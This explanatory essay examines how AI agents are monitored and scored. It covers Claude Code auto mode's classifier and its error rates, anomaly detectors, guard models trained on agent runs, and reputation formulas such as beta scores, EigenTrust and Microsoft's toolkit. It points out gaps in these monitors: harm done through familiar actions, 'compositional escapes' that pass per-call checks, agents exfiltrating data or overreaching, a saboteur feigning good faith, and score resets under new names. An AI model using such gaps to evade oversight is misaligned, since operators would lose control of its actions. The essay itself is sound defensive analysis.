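Auto mode's classifier is also a prompted model. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its account of the design. File reads and searches skip the classifier. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

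The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, and it also withholds tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

Anthropic compared this selection with two others. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it performed worse on the company's cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen selection still leaves out some relevant evidence. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found the name in a query or made it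 up.

The prompt instructs the model to judge a command by its real effect, not its wording, so commands joined together count as one action. The model compares the action with the grounds for blocking, then with a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Finally, it checks what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

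The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err towards blocking and outputs yes or no as a single token, the smallest unit of text it can produce. If this output allows the action, the action goes ahead. If it blocks the action, the model processes the same material again and reasons at length before giving a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system uses the slower reasoning only where it may be needed.

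Anthropic tested each stage on the two sets of real actions behind its published error rates and on a third, synthetic set.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

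The second stage can cancel a block but can't add one, because it never sees the actions that the first stage allowed. It can therefore only lower the false alarm rate and only raise the miss rate. The figures imply that it cancelled about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct blocks on the real cases. (The 6.6% can't be a simple count, since it would mean 3.4 cases out of 52. An average over repeated tests could produce it, but Anthropic doesn't explain the figure.)

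Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the base rate. With 10 unacceptable actions in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the first stage alone would catch about nine of them and raise about 850 false alarms. An operator who dropped the second stage would get one more correct block and about 800 more wrong ones. An operator who guards a production database might still accept that. Lowering the threshold of the logistic regression would have a similar effect, since any scorer that blocks more readily stops more good actions as well as more bad ones.

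A false alarm in auto mode is a fairly minor setback, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

Better information can improve a classifier's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier is now shown which files have changed, and before code leaves the machine, it is shown whether the destination is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to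 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real work. Its announcement also gives no new false alarm rate, so we can't tell how many more acceptable actions the new version blocks.

The published miss rates come from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test in which the miss rate was far higher.

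### A detector of unusual behaviour

The third design needs no labels. A detector learns what an agent normally does and raises an alarm when its recent behaviour is too different. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If Q(x) is the share of past tool calls that went to tool x, and P(x) is the share today, the divergence is the sum over all the tools:

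D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. In an invented example, a coding agent usually reads files, edits them and runs tests, but today it has uploaded many files.

| Tool call | Past share, Q | Today's share, P | P ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.089 |
| Edit a file | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.081 |
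| Run tests | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.059 |
| Upload a file | 0.02 | 0.30 | +0.812 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.583 |

On an ordinary day, with shares of 0.48, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.02, the divergence would be about 0.001. An operator with a threshold of 0.1 would get an alarm today, almost entirely because of the uploads.

The agent may be copying customer records to a stranger's server, or it may be moving the team's files to a new storage service, as its operator asked that morning. The shares are the same in both cases, so the divergence is 0.583 either way. A new but legitimate task raises the same alarm as a theft because the calculation doesn't include who authorised the uploads. The detector can also miss harm done through familiar actions. If the agent uploads two files on an ordinary day and one of them is a customer list, the divergence stays near zero.

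With four kinds of tool call, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.015 over 100 calls but about 0.15 over 10, so a threshold of 0.1 would be useless for short runs. A tool that the agent has never used before has a past share of zero, which makes the divergence infinite, so engineers usually add a small count to every tool. Swapping P and Q also changes the divergence, to 0.28 in the example.

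Shares of tool calls also ignore order. An agent that runs tests before each release and another that runs them afterwards can have identical shares. A finer comparison uses the probability of each action given everything that has happened so far in the run. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write the divergence between the runs of agents i and j as:

K = E Σ KL(π_i(· | h_t) ‖ π_j(· | h_t))

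Here h_t is the history of the run before step t, and π_i(· | h_t) gives agent i's probabilities for its next action. The formula adds up the differences across all steps and averages the total over the runs that agent i produces.

Measuring the distance between agents' behavior directly means running every agent and having every other agent's model score the results. Fujikawa and colleagues instead estimated it from a shared set of recorded runs. For eight models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, their better estimate ranked the 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order as direct measurement (rank correlation 0.95). However, the typical estimate was 7.5 times too large, so an operator could use it to find the agents that behave most differently but not to set an absolute threshold. The distance between two agents also doesn't show which is more trustworthy.

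### The three designs on the same task

An experiment on messages between agents allows a rough comparison of a trained classifier, a prompted model and a measure of unusualness. When several agents share a task, one that accepts a false or malicious message can pass the error on. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a scorer that uses the internal activity of the language model reading a message to estimate whether the message is trustworthy.

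Attention heads are the components of a language model that control how much weight it gives to each earlier piece of text. The researchers found that faulty messages tended to draw more attention than sound ones, and that different faults activated different heads. To turn this into an input, they combined each head's attention to all the words of a message and averaged it over the model's layers. Llama 3.1 8B, the model they mainly used, has 32 heads per layer, so each message became a list of 32 numbers.

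They then trained six logistic regressions on these lists, one each for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. The training data came from a collection of more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message had exactly one of the six faults. Each regression was trained on 1,500 messages with its fault and 1,500 without it, and returned the probability that a new message had the fault. If any of the six probabilities exceeded its threshold, the system removed the message.

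The first baseline was perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. In the second, a language model rated each message on the same six dimensions. The researchers tested all the scorers against four kinds of attack, on four sets of tasks and with three arrangements of agents.

| Scorer | Malicious messages flagged | Clean messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-based classifier | 77–90% | 7–10% |
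| Prompted model | 50–68% | 4–10% |
| Perplexity | 43–65% | 2–6% |

The attention-based scorer caught many more malicious messages than perplexity did, but it also flagged more clean messages in every setting. Perplexity would have caught more attacks with a threshold that allowed as many false alarms. Its weak result suggests that malicious messages need not be unusual. The attention-based system also sent uncertain factual claims to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could search the web, so attention alone doesn't account for the whole result.

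The researchers choose the thresholds with a formula that amounts to maximising the share of faulty messages caught minus the share of sound messages flagged. This gives the two rates equal weight, however rare malicious messages are.

False alarms reduced accuracy when there was no attack. He and colleagues write that the drop was less than 2%, but their results include larger losses. On programming tasks with all agents connected, adding the scorer raised the error rate from 28.7% to 32.8%. The six dimensions also do not include authority, and a clear, relevant and accurate message may still ask an agent to do something its operator has forbidden.

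### Why a run can be worse than its actions

In an example from *AgentDoG*, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei through a payment app. The agent searches the user's contacts and finds three people with that name: a colleague, a former classmate and a gym trainer. It assumes the user means the colleague and sends the money. The payment matches the request in name and amount, so a scorer given only the request and the payment would probably allow it. The evidence that the agent should have asked which Zhang Wei the user meant is in the search result.

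*TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to compress long runs for safety checks, reviews earlier benchmarks and concludes that evidence of harm is often spread over the user's instructions, the tools' outputs, the agent's plans and its actions. Reading a confidential file may be part of an agent's job, and so may posting to a public website, but doing both can leak the file's contents.

A scorer can read the history of a run but judge only a single action, as auto mode does. That helps with the payment if the history includes the search result. A run score can also cover the combined effect of the steps. *SciTrace* (2026) reports that a check of this kind, tested on agents that do scientific work, detected 63 of 80 "compositional escapes", apparently harmful combinations of steps that had passed the checks on individual calls.

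AgentDoG's formal definition is narrower, counting a run as unsafe if and only if at least one step is unsafe. This works only if the person or model labelling each step considers its full context. The definition also fits poorly with failures to act, although the laboratory lists inaction among the failures its guard model should recognise.

### Guard models trained on runs

The Shanghai laboratory generated more than 100,000 synthetic runs to train AgentDoG. For each one, a program chose a source of risk, a type of failure, a kind of harm and whether the agent would avoid the danger. Language models then wrote a run to match these choices, and automatic checks discarded about 48% of the runs. The guard model learned to label a complete run "safe" or "unsafe".

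The main test used 500 new runs, half of them unsafe. The runs averaged about nine turns and used tools that didn't appear in the training data. Four language models voted on the labels, and human experts reviewed all 227 runs on which the models disagreed. The laboratory reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe runs that a model flags. The error rates below follow from those figures and the even split between safe and unsafe runs.

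| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (based on Qwen3-4B) | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.2% | 6.4% |
| PolyGuard (guard model) | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (guard model) | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard model) | 93.2% | 0.0% |

Training the same small model on runs reduced both its false alarms and its missed unsafe runs, which changing the threshold could not have done. Llama Guard 3 and 4 produced no false alarms but missed most of the unsafe runs. The laboratory attributes these misses largely to the models' training on single prompts and short conversations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage because they were among the four models that voted on the labels.

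AgentDoG also had an advantage because the test runs came from the same process as the training runs. On ASSE-Safety, a benchmark from other researchers, the same version missed 22.7% of unsafe runs. AgentDoG was also much better at recognising an unsafe run than at explaining it. A version trained for diagnosis identified the source of the risk in 82.0% of cases but the type of failure in only 32.4%.

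*BraveGuard* (2026) provides separate evidence that training guard models on runs improves their accuracy. It tested guard models on runs by OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer, with GPT-5.5 as the underlying model. Existing guard models classified 38.79% of the runs correctly on average, while versions of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard trained on other OpenClaw runs averaged 82.38%. Because the training and test runs came from the same kind of agent, an operator with a different agent can't assume the same accuracy. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes another approach that, like the attention-based scorer, derives a run score from a model's internal states rather than from a written verdict.

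### What run scores cost

Errors on single actions accumulate over a run. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false alarm if its guard model flags any step. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, about 8% of safe runs with 20 checked actions would contain at least one false alarm, and about 33% of those with 100. With the 8.5% false alarm rate of auto mode's first stage, the share for 20 actions would be 83%. Judging the whole run once avoids this accumulation.

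DreamGuard uses a looser measure of success, which counts an unsafe run as caught if the guard model raises an alarm at any point before the run ends, even if the alarm concerns a harmless step or comes after the damage. An operator who wants to prevent harm needs to know how many alarms came before the damage.

The main drawback of a run score is its timing. A scorer that waits until the run ends can't stop the payment to the wrong Zhang Wei. One that rereads the run before every action can, but the amount it reads grows quickly with the length of the run. In a run of 100 actions, it would process 5,050 actions in total, compared with 100 for a scorer that looks at each action alone. Storing earlier computations reduces this work, and compression of the kind TRACE proposes shortens the input but may discard a detail that matters.

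Operators can use both kinds of score, as auto mode does with subagents. Its final review of a subagent's history comes after the subagent's actions have taken effect. If the review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, but with a security warning attached.

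## How scored actions become a score for the agent

An agent score combines the verdicts on many actions or runs into one number, which an operator uses to decide how much to rely on the agent next time. The score therefore depends on the third premise, that an agent's past predicts its future. In most published agent scores, a person wrote the formula and only the inputs come from the behaviour log.

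### The beta reputation score

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the beta reputation score in 2002, and *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to AI agents. The score requires only the number of good actions, g, and the number of bad ones, b.

Let θ be the probability that the agent's next action is good. Before seeing any evidence, the method treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If θ is the same for every action and the actions are independent, the probability of the observed record is proportional to θ^g (1 − θ)^b. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution of θ has the same shape. Statisticians call it a beta distribution, and its mean is the score:

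score = ∫ θ · θ^g (1 − θ)^b dθ / ∫ θ^g (1 − θ)^b dθ = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

An agent with 98 good actions and no bad ones scores 99/100, or 0.99. One bad action lowers the score to 99/101, or about 0.98. The drop is the same whether the agent overwrote a scratch file or deleted a production database, because the formula uses the number of bad actions, not their severity. An operator could count the database deletion as 50 bad actions, which would lower the score to 99/150, or 0.66. But the operator would have to choose that number, and the score would no longer be the probability that the next action is good.

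The 0.99 is also weaker evidence about the agent than it seems. The starting assumption gives a new agent a score of 0.5, as if half its actions would be bad, and 98 clean actions only partly offset it, leaving a 5% chance that more than 3% of the agent's actions are unacceptable. To be 95% sure that the share is below 1 in 1,000, an operator would need about 3,000 clean actions in a row. Even 3,000 is enough only if the actions are independent, and an agent that misreads an instruction may repeat the same mistake fifty times in one run.

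The action scorer's errors also affect the counts. Suppose an operator counts every flagged action as bad and the scorer has the error rates Anthropic reports for auto mode. Over 10,000 actions, an agent that did nothing wrong would get about 40 flags, all false, and an agent with 10 unacceptable actions would get about 48. Chance alone moves a count of 40 up or down by about 6, so the two agents could easily be ranked in the wrong order. An agent whose job involves sensitive tools may also get more false alarms than one that edits documents, which would lower its score because of the kind of work it does.

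### Forgetting old evidence

The basic formula gives an action from two years ago as much weight as one from this morning. If the agent has changed since then, the old evidence only describes how it used to behave. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the old counts each time new evidence arrives.

Sarker and colleagues use a factor of 0.9. Their agents play a series of negotiation games, and after each game a program multiplies the old counts by this factor and adds the new evidence. Each game adds at most one unit, divided between good and bad in proportion to what the agent observed. The total therefore cannot exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the score stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

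After a long perfect record, one entirely bad game lowers the score from about 0.92 to 0.83. After 22 good games, it is back to about 0.91. The effect of a ruinous act fades as quickly as that of a trivial one. If an agent stops playing, its score also drifts back towards 0.5, the score of an agent with no record.

An operator who shortens the score's memory can detect changes in the agent sooner, but loses the evidence needed to show that serious errors are rare. With a ceiling of 0.92, this version of the score couldn't distinguish an agent that errs once in 100 actions from one that errs once in 10,000.

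### Weighting ratings by the rater's standing

Where agents rate one another, a score also has to allow for unreliable raters. EigenTrust, an algorithm that researchers at Stanford University published in 2003, does this for file-sharing networks, where a computer may offer corrupted or fake files. Each computer i subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from j from its satisfactory ones to get s_ij. It then converts these differences into shares of its total trust, with negative values set to zero:

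c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

The shares add up to 1, so a dishonest computer can't gain influence by giving its friends enormous ratings. The algorithm next weights each rating by the standing of whoever gave it:

t_j = Σ_i t_i c_ij

If a rater with a standing of 0.40 gives an agent half of its trust, the agent gains 0.20, but if the rater's standing is 0.04, the agent gains only 0.02. The raters' standings also depend on ratings, so the algorithm starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until the values barely change.

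EigenTrust's scores rank the members of a network but aren't probabilities. They add up to 1, so the average is 0.1 in a network of ten agents and 0.001 in a network of a thousand. EigenTrust also assumes that a computer that supplies good files is a good judge of other suppliers, which may not be true of agents. A downloader can open a file to check it, but agents often rate one another after seeing only part of what the other did. A group of agents could also raise their scores by rating one another highly.

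### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft announced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* explains how the toolkit scores an agent from 0 to 1,000 on the basis of five measures, with these default weights:

| Measure | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 25% | Verdicts of the toolkit's policy engine |
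| Security posture | 25% | Whether the agent stayed within its assigned boundaries |
| Output quality | 20% | Whether the recipient accepted the output |
| Resource efficiency | 15% | Whether the agent kept to its budget for text and computing |
| Collaboration health | 15% | Whether its connections with other agents succeeded |

Each measure is an exponential moving average with a factor of 0.1. When a new signal arrives, the toolkit adds 90% of the old value to 10% of the signal's value. Signal values range from 0 for a violation to 100 for full compliance.

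A new agent starts at 500. A score of 900 or more makes it a "verified partner", 700 to 899 "trusted", 400 to 699 "standard", 200 to 399 "probationary", and anything lower "untrusted". Under the default settings, the toolkit automatically revokes an agent if its score falls below 300, before it reaches the "untrusted" tier.

Suppose an agent with a perfect record breaks one policy. Its compliance drops from 100 to 90, and because compliance has a weight of 25%, the total drops by 25 points. The agent then completes tasks without further trouble. The toolkit records each task success as 100 for both output quality and policy compliance, so each success removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the agent's compliance and 100.

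| Point in the record | Policy compliance | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect record | 100 | 1,000 |
| After one violation | 90 | 975 |
| After 7 successes | 95.2 | 988 |
| After 22 successes | 99.0 | 997.5 |

After 22 successes the agent has regained about nine tenths of what it lost. Microsoft counts success towards compliance because, it says, the agent "followed rules", but a finished task doesn't show that. In the fictional log described earlier, the agent copied a customer table to a temporary folder without an error. If the policy engine had no rule against the copy, a program that reported it as a success would have raised the agent's compliance score.

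The weights also limit how far any one kind of misconduct can lower the score. If an agent broke one policy in every task it completed, its score would settle between 868 and 882, because each success offsets much of the violation before it. If the compliance measure received only violations, it would fall to zero, but an agent with perfect marks on the other measures would still score 750 and count as "trusted".

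These calculations assume that the total is a weighted sum. The tutorial, which covers the Python version of the toolkit, lists the weights and each measure's "contribution" but doesn't give the formula for the total. Microsoft's version for the Rust programming language takes an unweighted average of the measures that have received a signal and multiplies it by 10, according to the source code in docs.rs' *agentmesh 3.7.0*. In that version, one violation after a perfect record on all five measures lowers the score by 20 points, or by 50 if the agent has a record on only two. The Rust version also revokes agents below 200, so a score of 250 would stop an agent in the Python version but not in the Rust version.

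Because the Rust code takes a plain average of its measures, a good action can lower an agent's score. A measure starts at 50 when its first signal arrives, and a good signal raises it to 55. An agent with a long, nearly perfect record on policy compliance alone scores close to 1,000. If it then has its first successful exchange with another agent, the new measure enters the average at 55 and the total drops to about 775. The code is a public preview and may change, but for now an operator can't compare scores from the two versions.

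The toolkit's standard command for reporting that an agent crossed a security boundary always enters a 0, however serious the breach. An engineer can instead enter a value by hand, such as 0.5 for a partial violation, which lowers the penalty for a minor breach but doesn't raise it for a severe one. A separate part of the toolkit, the network trust engine, gives each event a severity from 0 to 1. In Microsoft's example, after an event of severity 0.5, the agent loses 50 points and an agent it has worked with loses 7.5. At that rate, the agent would lose 100 points for the most severe event, so an agent with a perfect score would drop to 900 and still be a "verified partner". The example settings also take away 2 points for each hour without a positive signal, so a week without one would take away 336 points, more than three times the loss from the most severe event.

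The tutorial's final program, which combines the toolkit's components, omits the network trust engine. It counts every successful tool call as a task success, so an agent could recover from a violation by reading 22 files. It also leaves the score unchanged when a policy blocks a request and never reports a violation to the scoring engine, so the policy compliance score can only rise. Earlier parts of the tutorial explain how to record violations, but an operator who copied this teaching example unchanged would have a compliance measure that never detected a breach.

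### Fitting the weights to outcomes

Microsoft's engineers chose the weights, and the tutorial offers no evidence that agents with higher scores go on to cause less harm. An operator could instead estimate the weights from data, with the same kind of logistic regression that scores single actions. Each row of training data would contain one agent's values on the five measures at the start of a month, and the label would be whether the agent had a confirmed incident that month.

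The fitted weights might be very different from Microsoft's. If agents that exceed their computing budget cause no more incidents than others, resource efficiency would get a weight near zero. A high score on some measures could even count against an agent, as it would for output quality, for example, if recipients accepted more output from agents that cut corners. The total would also become an estimated probability of an incident, which an operator could check against later events.

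It is hard to find enough incidents to fit the weights. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten incidents for every weight, so five measures would need 50. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach would barely be enough to fit the weights and would leave too few to test them, and they all come from one company's agent. If one agent in a hundred has a confirmed incident in a given month, an operator would need about 5,000 monthly records to fit the weights and a similar number to test them. Few operators run that many agents, and pooling records across companies works only if they agree on what counts as an incident.

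The selective labels problem also applies here. If an operator has already taken database access away from low-scoring agents, the regression could link low scores to safety. The measures must also date from before the incident. If an investigation lowers an agent's compliance score and the training data include the lowered value, the regression will appear to predict the incident from a score that was lowered because of it.

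### Language models as judges of a track record

A language model can also judge an agent by reading its history, without a formula. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. In the main version of the test, a model sees five past questions with the answers of four other agents, one of which is always right while the other three are always wrong. The model has to name the most reliable agent before it sees a new question and the four agents' answers to it.

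The table shows how often each model named the right agent. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. MMLU-Pro contains questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA contains harder science questions. The researchers had trained the two small Qwen models by rewarding them for naming the right agent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 92.5% |
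| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 40.0% |

The history doesn't include the correct answers, so a model has to work out who was right. This probably explains why the small models did so much worse on GPQA, where they often can't answer the questions correctly. An operator who asks a model to judge an agent's record would face the same problem, since the model can only count a mistake against the agent if it detects it. The GPQA results also come from just 40 test questions, so each question is worth 2.5 percentage points.

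Separating the history from the new question mattered. When Zhou and colleagues gave small models both at once and trained them only to answer correctly, the models learned little from the history. They relied mostly on the agents' answers to the new question, and their accuracy barely changed when the reliable and unreliable agents swapped roles.

Sarker and colleagues use a more realistic task, in which agents' conduct is open to interpretation. Five agents negotiate over a project with five issues, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent wants the talks to fail but pretends to bargain in good faith. The same five agents play 20 games, each over a new project. From earlier games, they see only the trust scores they have formed of one another, not the transcripts.

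For the beta score, each agent reads the transcript after a game and counts every other agent's good and bad actions. Making a compromise is good if another party confirms it, and demanding an option but then rejecting it when somebody offers it is bad. Firm bargaining counts as neither, since an honest agent may have good reason to refuse an offer. A program then turns the counts into scores, and the saboteur counts as detected if it has the lowest score.

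In the main set of games, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast detected the saboteur in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. The researchers also let the models compute trust from a fixed list of criteria or from criteria of their own. Each of these methods beat the beta score with one model and did worse with the other, so the beta score was the safest choice when the judging model wasn't known in advance.

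Knowing who the saboteur was didn't by itself lead to more deals. The table shows how often Grok agents reached agreement in games with one hard bargainer. The margins of error are about 5 to 10 points.

| What the agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores alone | 35.5% |
| Advice on using trust scores, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
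| The same advice, with random scores | 55.5% |
| The same advice, with beta scores | 68.5% |

The largest gain required both informative scores and advice on how to use them. Without the advice, an honest agent often voted against an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, and since the saboteur voted against it too, the deal failed. The benefit also varied by model. Gemini agents reached agreement in 46.0% of the same games with advice and beta scores, only slightly more than the 45.0% with the scores alone.

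Both studies give the third premise limited support. When agents behave consistently, language models can recognise the pattern from a short history and use it in the next round. But the researchers made the behaviour consistent. The reliable agent in the question test was always right, and the saboteur kept the same hidden goal for all 20 games. The models also chose among four candidates, and there was always a clear answer, while an operator may have a hundred agents and not know whether any of them is dangerous.

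Harmful actions are also much rarer than wrong answers. Suppose one agent commits an unacceptable action once in 1,000 and another ten times in 1,000. After five actions each, as in the question test, there is about a 95% chance that neither has committed one. Neither study involved agents with access to files, databases or payments, so we don't know from them whether a good record predicts safe use of that access. A suitable test would record the scores of many working agents, wait a month, and check whether the low-scoring ones had caused more confirmed harm. To be useful, the scores would also have to predict harm better than assuming that every agent causes it at the average rate.

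### A new model behind an old name

An agent's score is usually attached to its name or cryptographic key, and both can stay the same when the maker replaces the agent's model. In Microsoft's tutorial, the example entry in the toolkit's registry lists an agent's name, owner, abilities, key and trust score, but not its model.

Suppose an agent has 999 good actions and one bad one, which gives it a beta score of 0.998. Its maker then installs a model that gets 5% of its actions wrong. After another 100 actions, 5 of them bad, the score is still 0.994. A count that began with the new model would give 0.94, close to the true rate of 0.95. The score takes longer to reflect the change when the old record is longer and better.

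Zhou and colleagues tested a sudden reversal of this kind. The agent with the perfect history answered the new question incorrectly, and an agent with a bad history answered it correctly. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, in the version where models saw the other agents' answers but not their reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without other agents | Good record continues | Good record reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
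| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points from a record that stayed accurate and lost 39 from one that had become misleading. GPT-5-mini gained less but lost nothing, apparently because it relied more on its own knowledge of the answer. This gives operators a reason to keep checking individual actions even when an agent has an excellent score.

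A detector of unusual behaviour may also reveal the change if the new model uses its tools in different proportions. Microsoft's network trust engine includes a detector based on KL divergence, and the tutorial sets its alarm threshold at 0.5.

The safest response to a known change of model is to restart the record, but after a minor update this discards evidence that probably still applies. An operator could keep a tenth of the old counts, which in the example gives a score of 0.97 after the 100 new actions. How much to keep depends on how similar the models are, which the operator can test by having both attempt the same tasks on copies of real systems. Changes to an agent's instructions or tools need the same check, because they can alter its behaviour as much as a new model can.

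### A good record in a different task

The beta formula assumes that every action has the same chance of being good, so it counts all kinds of work together. An agent with 95 good file edits and 3 good payments scores 0.99. Almost all of that evidence concerns files, so the score could mislead an operator deciding whether to let the agent make larger payments. Counting only payments, the score is 4/5, or 0.80.

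Separate scores for each kind of task avoid this error but leave little evidence for each score. The tasks that matter most tend to have the shortest records. For example, an agent may edit files all day but make only one payment a month. The operator could give file edits some weight when scoring payments, but only with evidence that agents that are careful with files are also careful with money. That requires records from many agents that have done both.

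Neither study tests such a transfer. Zhou and colleagues draw the history and the new questions from the same set, so they never use an agent's record in science to decide whether to trust it on another kind of task. Sarker and colleagues change the project from game to game but keep the same parties, rules and saboteur's goal. Even the ability to judge a record may not carry over. Qwen 3-4B identified the reliable agent 96.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro but 52.5% on GPQA, so an operator who had checked it only on the easier MMLU-Pro questions would have overestimated how well it could judge agents on GPQA.

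### An agent with no record

An agent with no recorded actions has a beta score of 0.5. An agent with 50 good actions and 50 bad ones has the same score, although the operator knows much more about it. The score therefore needs to appear with the number of actions it is based on.

In the negotiation games, this ambiguity meant that an operator who saw only the saboteur's score could have taken it for a newcomer. Its average beta score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about the same as a newcomer's, because agents reported little bad conduct by it. It stood out only because the honest agents' scores had risen to between 0.75 and 0.80. An agent whose score had fallen below a newcomer's could raise it by coming back under a new name.

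Microsoft's starting score of 500 also places a new agent in the "standard" tier before it has done anything. In the Rust code, five good signals on a single measure raise a new agent's score to 705. Sixteen raise it to 907, which is in the top tier, although sixteen harmless actions provide almost no evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

A better starting point than 50% is the record of similar agents. If agents with the same model, instructions and tools have acted acceptably 99.9% of the time, that rate is a more sensible first estimate, although the new agent may face different users and data. The operator can also run the agent on staged tasks before giving it real access. This is an easy way to build a record, and the tasks can include dangerous situations that would rarely arise in ordinary work. But staged tasks differ from the real one, and the agent may behave differently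 with a real database.

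## What the number means and how it is tested

The fourth premise is that an operator can read a trust score as a risk, which requires the score to be calibrated. Most published tests address the easier question of whether unacceptable actions tend to get higher scores than acceptable ones.

### Ranking and calibration

In an invented example, two scorers rate the same 1,000 actions, 27 of which are unacceptable. Both sort the actions into the same three groups but give the groups different probabilities.

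| Actions in the group | Unacceptable actions | Observed share | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 8 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Scorer A is calibrated, because its probabilities match the observed shares. Scorer B puts the groups in the same order but overstates the risk in each. An operator who blocked every action with an estimated risk above 15% would block 20 actions with scorer A and all 1,000 with scorer B.

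Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unacceptable action has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Both scorers have an AUROC of 0.80 because the measure depends only on the order of the scores.

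The Brier score also takes the probabilities into account. For N actions with stated probabilities p_i, and outcomes y_i that equal 1 for unacceptable actions and 0 for acceptable ones, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Scorer A gets 0.021 and scorer B gets 0.077. A program that gave every action the average risk of 2.7% would get 0.026, so scorer B is worse than that program and scorer A is only slightly better. Scorer A's margin is small because unacceptable actions are rare. If only one action in 10,000 were unacceptable, a program that always answered "zero risk" would get 0.0001, so a low Brier score means little without a baseline for comparison.

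Scorer B's fault is easy to correct. With enough outcomes, an engineer can replace each score with the share of unacceptable actions observed at that score, which statisticians call recalibration. Recalibration can't fix poor ranking, because it can't separate good and bad actions that received the same score. Outcomes also tend to be scarcest at the top of the scale. If 10 of 20 actions in the riskiest group were unacceptable, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 70%.

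### How many alarms are real

Claude Code's auto mode returns a yes or a no, so there is no probability to calibrate. An operator can still ask how likely it is that a blocked action was unacceptable. If π is the base rate, d is the share of unacceptable actions that the scorer catches and f is its false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives:

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

By Anthropic's published rates, auto mode blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions (f) and 83% of unacceptable ones (d). Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is unacceptable. A million actions would then include 100 unacceptable ones, and auto mode would block 83 of them. It would also block about 4,000 acceptable actions, so about 2% of the actions it blocked would be unacceptable.

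| Assumed base rate | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per real alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 0.5 |
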